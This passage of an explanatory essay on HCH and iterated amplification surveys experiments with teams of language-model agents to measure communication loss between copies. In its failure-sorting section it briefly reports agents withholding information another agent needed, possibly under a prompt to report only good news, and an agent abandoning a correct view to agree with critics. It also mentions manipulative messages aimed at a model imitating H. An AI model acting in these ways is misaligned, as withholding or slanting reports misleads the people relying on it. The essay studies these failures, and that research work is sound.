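Christiano's designs partly address the problem of explaining. In a version called strong HCH, two copies can exchange several messages instead of one question and one answer. Messages can also contain pointers to stored material or to other copies. A copy who doesn't understand her subquestion can ask what it means, and one who doubts a claim can ask the copy who made it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists Mosaic as a prototype for splitting questions using such pointers.

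With a pointer to the film review, a judge could have read all 5,000 characters in about four minutes. That would have corrected the mistake about the high-school activists, but she would have had to suspect that something was missing, and the word "kids" looked clear enough. One participant in the 2022 debate thought that if people passed pointers reliably, strong HCH could support something more like a society than a bureaucracy, but he didn't think anyone could count on them to do so.

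Christiano has also proposed keeping messages short. A long message can contain something that makes its reader behave badly, such as a manipulative argument or, for an AI system trained to imitate H, an input unlike any in its training. If a message could contain only three words from a list of a thousand, there would be a billion possible messages, and testers could try a fair share of them in advance. With 400 characters, using only letters and spaces, the number of possible messages has 573 digits. Christiano calls the aim of making such failures rarer "security amplification".

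Ought limited participants for a different reason, to make sure they really divided the work. It came to favour a limit of about 400 characters because limits of 90 seconds had made them frantic.

Short messages cause compression loss, as happened with the film reviews at 200 characters, but they also leave less room for a persuasive mistake and less chance that a message will turn a copy away from the goal she started with. Combining short messages with pointers would keep all the material available, as long as each copy opened only a small piece at a time. But then no copy would read the whole paragraph about the woman who finally snaps, and the copies would have to work out from separate sentences that the reviewer liked the film.

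## Language-model agents that are copies of one model

Unlike H, a language model can be copied and run a thousand times. Engineers build teams of "agents", programs in which a language model works through a task step by step and can use tools such as a web browser. Often every agent in a team runs on the same model. One agent divides up the task, and the others work on the parts and send it written reports. Such teams allow experiments that would be impossible with people, because a researcher can give one copy exactly what another copy has read.

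### What copies of a model share

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to text. They therefore share background knowledge, vocabulary and trained habits, such as how readily they give way to criticism. Each agent has its own context, which is everything it has read and written since it started. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so even two agents with the same context may answer differently, but they still aren't independent judges. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) argues that repeated samples from one configuration give redundant evidence. This is the same problem of shared errors that limits majority votes.

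Copies of a model needn't share goals either, because each agent also has a role prompt, an opening instruction such as "You are the reviewer". Suppose one copy is told to sell a used car for as much as possible and another to buy it for as little as possible. Each has a reason to mislead the other, although their weights are identical. A milder conflict can arise by accident. If a reviewer's prompt requires it to list three faults in every report, it will list three even when the report has none, and the resulting damage is still agency loss.

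*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of the failures it lists can't occur in a team that serves one person, and some acts that are loyal to one agent's employer are failures for another's. An experiment meant as evidence about HCH therefore needs the same goal in every prompt as well as the same weights in every agent.

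### A text translated a hundred times

The simplest experiment with copies is a chain. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a model translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back a hundred times, starting each round from the previous version. The texts were book summaries, film scripts and news articles. A stronger model then split each version into single facts and checked them against the original.

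In one news article, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. The model repeatedly translated the article into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion, and by the hundredth, the bus had become a small car.

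Translating through French, German or Dutch damaged the text much less than translating through Thai. The worst results came from rounds that passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, with the work split randomly between two models. After ten such rounds, or fifty translations, 5.4% of the facts in the text still agreed with the original, and after a hundred rounds 4% did.

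These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Mohamed and colleagues repeated the French chain at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. At the highest temperature they tried, accuracy kept falling. With almost no randomness, it dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. A likely reason is that a model without randomness soon reaches a text that comes back unchanged when translated into French and back, so further rounds have no effect. Williamson's formula, which takes the same fraction off at every level, would be badly wrong for such a chain.

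A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, also preserved more of the facts.

No agent in these chains had its own goal, and no rule limited message length. The copy that turned a lorry driver into a bus made an error of ability. But a later copy that could see the original article would have corrected the mistake, so the lasting damage is communication loss. Much the same happened in Ought's relay, where forty players passed along a faulty line of code.

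A model may also read its own writing a little better than another model's. When two different models took turns translating through French, the text degraded slightly more than when either worked alone. Chains that rephrased English text showed the same pattern, with three models together doing worst. With Thai, however, the mixed chain's result fell between those of the two single-model chains. The differences were small, and the rephrasing test used only 30 articles.

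### One agent against a team

Another way to look for communication loss is to compare one agent with a team of copies on the same task, giving both the same total computation. The single agent has no handovers, so if it does better, the team's messages may be the cause.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a single agent should be able to do at least as well as a team. By the data-processing inequality, the team's messages can't contain more information about the answer than the full context available to a single agent. The single agent could also write the same messages to itself and use them as the team would have. Tran and Kiela found that single agents did better on questions that require linking several facts when both sides had the same budget of "thinking tokens" (tokens are the words and parts of words that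 a model reads and writes).

*PACE* (2026) points out that the argument holds only if the budget is fixed and the single agent reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. The second condition often fails, because models lose track of details in long texts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this as a trade-off between what one agent misses in a long context and what a team loses at each handover. If long contexts do no harm, the single agent is always at least as good as the team.

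Suppose a single agent with a long context gets each step of a ten-step task right 97% of the time. It completes the task 74% of the time. A team of agents with short contexts gets each step right 99% of the time but needs four handovers, each of which preserves 97% of what matters, so it completes the task 80% of the time. A researcher who compared only these two completion rates would miss the communication loss, because the team would have reached 90% without the handovers.

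The largest experiment of this type shows that how a team compares with a single agent depends greatly on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. This table compares single agents with teams in which a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results.

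| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

(The rows for software faults and the command line rest on only 20 problems for each combination, so their small differences mean little.)

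Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3%. The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while others read the company's filings and estimate the effect on its operations. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and didn't get far enough with any of them.

The Minecraft tasks can hardly be divided among agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team gave the recipe to one agent, told a second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and left the crafting to a third. It then used much of its budget on messages about this three-step job. This is communication loss in the sense of Radner's models, where the loss includes the resources used to exchange information, and it can occur even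 when every message is clear. A better coordinator would have given the whole job to one agent, so the coordinator's poor judgment also contributed.

Kim and colleagues say they gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt on average. They also report that single agents had three times as many successes per thousand tokens as coordinated teams, although overall success rates were almost the same. These statements can both be true only if the equal budget left out some of the teams' tokens, perhaps those in messages. If so, the teams used more computation but did no better on average.

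Their breakdown of errors shows that handovers don't cause every lost detail. The rate at which single agents failed to use something they had already established was 16 to 25%. This can't be communication loss, since no other agent was involved. In teams with a coordinator the rate was only 8.3%, probably because the coordinator brought the relevant facts together again. The rate of failures between agents, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what, was 1.8% in those teams and 12.4% in teams that had a coordinator but also let workers message each other directly.

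In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The paper also reports that agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times when they worked separately and nobody compared their answers, and 4.4 times under a coordinator. These larger figures should be read with care because Kim and colleagues estimated them from the tokens in the agents' records.

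### Sorting failed runs by cause

Success rates alone don't explain why a system failed, so some researchers have read the transcripts. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in seven popular systems into 14 types, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents (here meaning that they work at cross purposes), and checking of results. Experts developed the types by reading 150 transcripts and agreed closely on how to apply them, but a language model labeled the final dataset of more than 1,600 transcripts.

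In an earlier version, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, three of the types bear directly on communication:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent didn't ask about something unclear | 11.65% |
| An agent withheld information that another needed | 1.66% |
| An agent ignored what another had told it | 0.17% |

Copies of a model may lose more by withholding or ignoring information than the transcripts from these systems suggest. The agents shared a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* notes, so they had less to withhold than copies that see only their own subquestion. Withheld information is also hard to spot in a transcript, because the labeller has to know what an agent knew, notice that it left something out and judge that another agent needed it.

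The types describe what an agent did but not why. An agent that doesn't ask about an unclear instruction may not have noticed that it was unclear. That is a failure of ability, and the resulting gap in what the agent knows is communication loss. An agent that withholds a fact may have misjudged its importance or may be following a role prompt to report only good news. To find out which, researchers would have to apply the test for doubtful cases and run the agent again with the full purpose of the task in its context, which is far easier to do with a model than with a clinic manager.

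*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents estimating the probability of an event failed for different reasons. In one, an agent had the right view but gave it up when the others criticized it. The information had reached everyone, so a longer message would not have helped. The cause was probably a trained habit of agreeing or a prompt that encouraged consensus. In the other case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. This resembles the retold forecasts, which kept the claim but lost the information about how reliable it was.

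Shared memory also creates problems. Some agents in Cemri and colleagues' transcripts lost the conversation's history, restarted the conversation or repeated steps the team had already completed. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, these failures depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

Fixed message formats can also do harm. In one system that *MASLab* (2025) examined, an agent had to list the helpers it wanted to recruit in a prescribed format. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting mistakes caused 53% of the failures on a test of general knowledge and 57% on a mathematics test. The model lacked the ability to keep to the format, and the software discarded messages that a human colleague could easily have read. Copies of H could use much less strict formats.

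### Facts that only one copy has

In most of these tasks, every agent could have seen the whole problem. HCH is closer to a situation in which the necessary facts start out in different places. HiddenBench (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests groups in which each agent has only some of the facts needed for a decision. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) reports that, across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time.

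If the agents want the same outcome, the 50-point gap between the two is communication loss. The other 19 points, which the single agent also lost, mostly reflect limits of ability. The agents were free to discuss the decision, so a lack of room to communicate is unlikely to explain all of the communication loss. Groups of people behave similarly, spending their discussions on what everyone already knows. Making agents disclose their facts in a structured way before deciding improved the results.

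Chu and Shen tried to find out where such losses come from. Every agent in a team used the same small open model, mainly Qwen3.5 with 9 or 27 billion parameters. One agent had the customer's order and another had the specifications of the delivered product. A delivery was correct if the connector matched and the product met the order's requirements for capacity and temperature.

In one version, each agent reported only how likely it thought a match was. Suppose a match depends only on the connector, which comes in two equally common types. Whichever type an agent sees, its honest answer is 50%, so the reports convey nothing, even though they are truthful and both readers understand them perfectly. Combining the two answers gives 50% again, although the two agents together know for certain whether the connectors match.

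With all three requirements, the combined reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Only 18 of the 64 possible pairs match if a higher rating always satisfies a lower requirement, so always answering "no match" would do about as well. When the agents' software copied the actual specifications to a reader running on the same model, the reader was right in all 60 cases. The lost accuracy was compression loss, and reporting a different kind of fact removed it completely. In a related task with nine settings, the larger model's extra loss from reporting probabilities was within 0.03 bits of the theoretical loss, so the agents' mistakes contributed little to it.

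A second task tested whether it helps to ask what information is needed before sending it. One agent had a table of 16 or 64 error codes, each marked "service needed" or "not needed", and another knew which code mattered. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the table holder had to write without knowing the code, many entries didn't fit, and the final reader was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the table holder received the code first, the reader was right in all 100.

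A better code worked as well as asking. A table of 64 yes/no entries is 64 bits, or sixteen hexadecimal digits. In this form the whole table fitted into one message, and the reader was right in all 50 cases Chu and Shen tried. This is a small example of the special codes that Crémer, Garicano and Prat studied in firms. The code works only if both sides know the order of the entries, which copies could agree on beforehand.

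With 1,024 entries, the full table still fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. The message was complete, so the three errors were failures of ability. When the researchers gave the model eight times as much room to think, it was right in all 25 cases. A copy of H who received everything she needed in a dense file might fail similarly after fifteen minutes, and an outside observer could easily mistake this for poor communication.

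When a smaller model, Gemma, was able to ask for help, it left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, and the team did slightly worse than when asking was not possible. Other copies of Gemma would probably make the same mistake.

### Varying only the message limit

These studies suggest a direct way to measure communication loss. An experimenter could scatter the facts needed for a task over a tree of agents that all run on the same model, with the same statement of the goal and the same number of tokens each for thinking. The experimenter would then vary only the maximum message length, from 16 tokens to 64, to 256 and so on. In a final run, every agent would receive everything that any of them has read.

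The value of the final run corresponds to V₁, and the value under each message limit is as much of V₂ as the model can achieve, so the difference between them is communication loss. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses γ(m) for the curve this would trace, which shows how much survives a message of m tokens. Repeating the experiment with deeper trees would show whether losses multiply from level to level. Researchers could then add conflicting role prompts to measure V₃ and therefore agency loss.

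Longer messages take more computation to write and read, so the researchers would have to pad the short ones or adjust for the difference. The final run should keep the same tree of agents, because if one agent replaced it, the result would also include whatever the team gained by dividing the work, as with the financial questions. Agents also need enough room to think, or the score with full information will be too low, as it was for the table with 1,024 entries.

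Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. Chu and Shen come closest, with one model per team, limits of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and a reader with full information for comparison. But their methods used different amounts of computation, since sending facts in a fixed order took one model call, while asking and replying took three. They suggest equal computation as a next step. They also tested a short exchange with yes/no answers rather than a tree of several levels.

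Other studies vary how much agents can say to each other. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) compared one-word messages with short sentences and found that both often made models' choices steadier, but steadiness doesn't measure how much information arrived. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams that exchanged no messages succeeded 37% of the time, and teams that debated succeeded 48% of the time. The debating teams also took an average of 26 turns instead of 11, so we can't attribute the whole difference in success to communication.

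### From copies of a model to copies of a person

The results that depend least on a model's abilities are the safest to apply to HCH. If two copies of H each report a 50% chance that the connectors match, a third copy learns nothing from their reports about whether they do, however clever she is. A copy who doesn't know which of a thousand entries matters has to send all of them or wait for a question. These limits come from how the facts are distributed and what a message may contain.

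The models' error rates don't carry over to H, because a new model can halve them within a year while H stays the same. Models and people also fail for different reasons. A model can read a long contract without getting bored, so experiments with models may miss what happens when a bored copy of H stops at page ten. H is unlikely to make some of the models' errors, such as changing a lorry driver into a bus or repeating a step she has just completed. She might also defend a correct minority view where the forecasting agent gave way, but her pride would make her defend a wrong one too.

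Time limits also affect models and human copies differently. A person who reads 5,000 characters in four minutes can read about 19,000 in fifteen minutes, or roughly 5,000 tokens, with no time left to think. One of Chu and Shen's runs gave the model room for 65,536 tokens. A full transcript that would solve a model's problem could use up a human copy's whole turn.

One important similarity between copies of a model and copies of H is that what they need to tell one another is mostly new. Copies of a model trained to imitate H, as iterated amplification proposes, would resemble her more closely. The tree would then consist of models, and researchers could test them to measure directly how much the tree loses.
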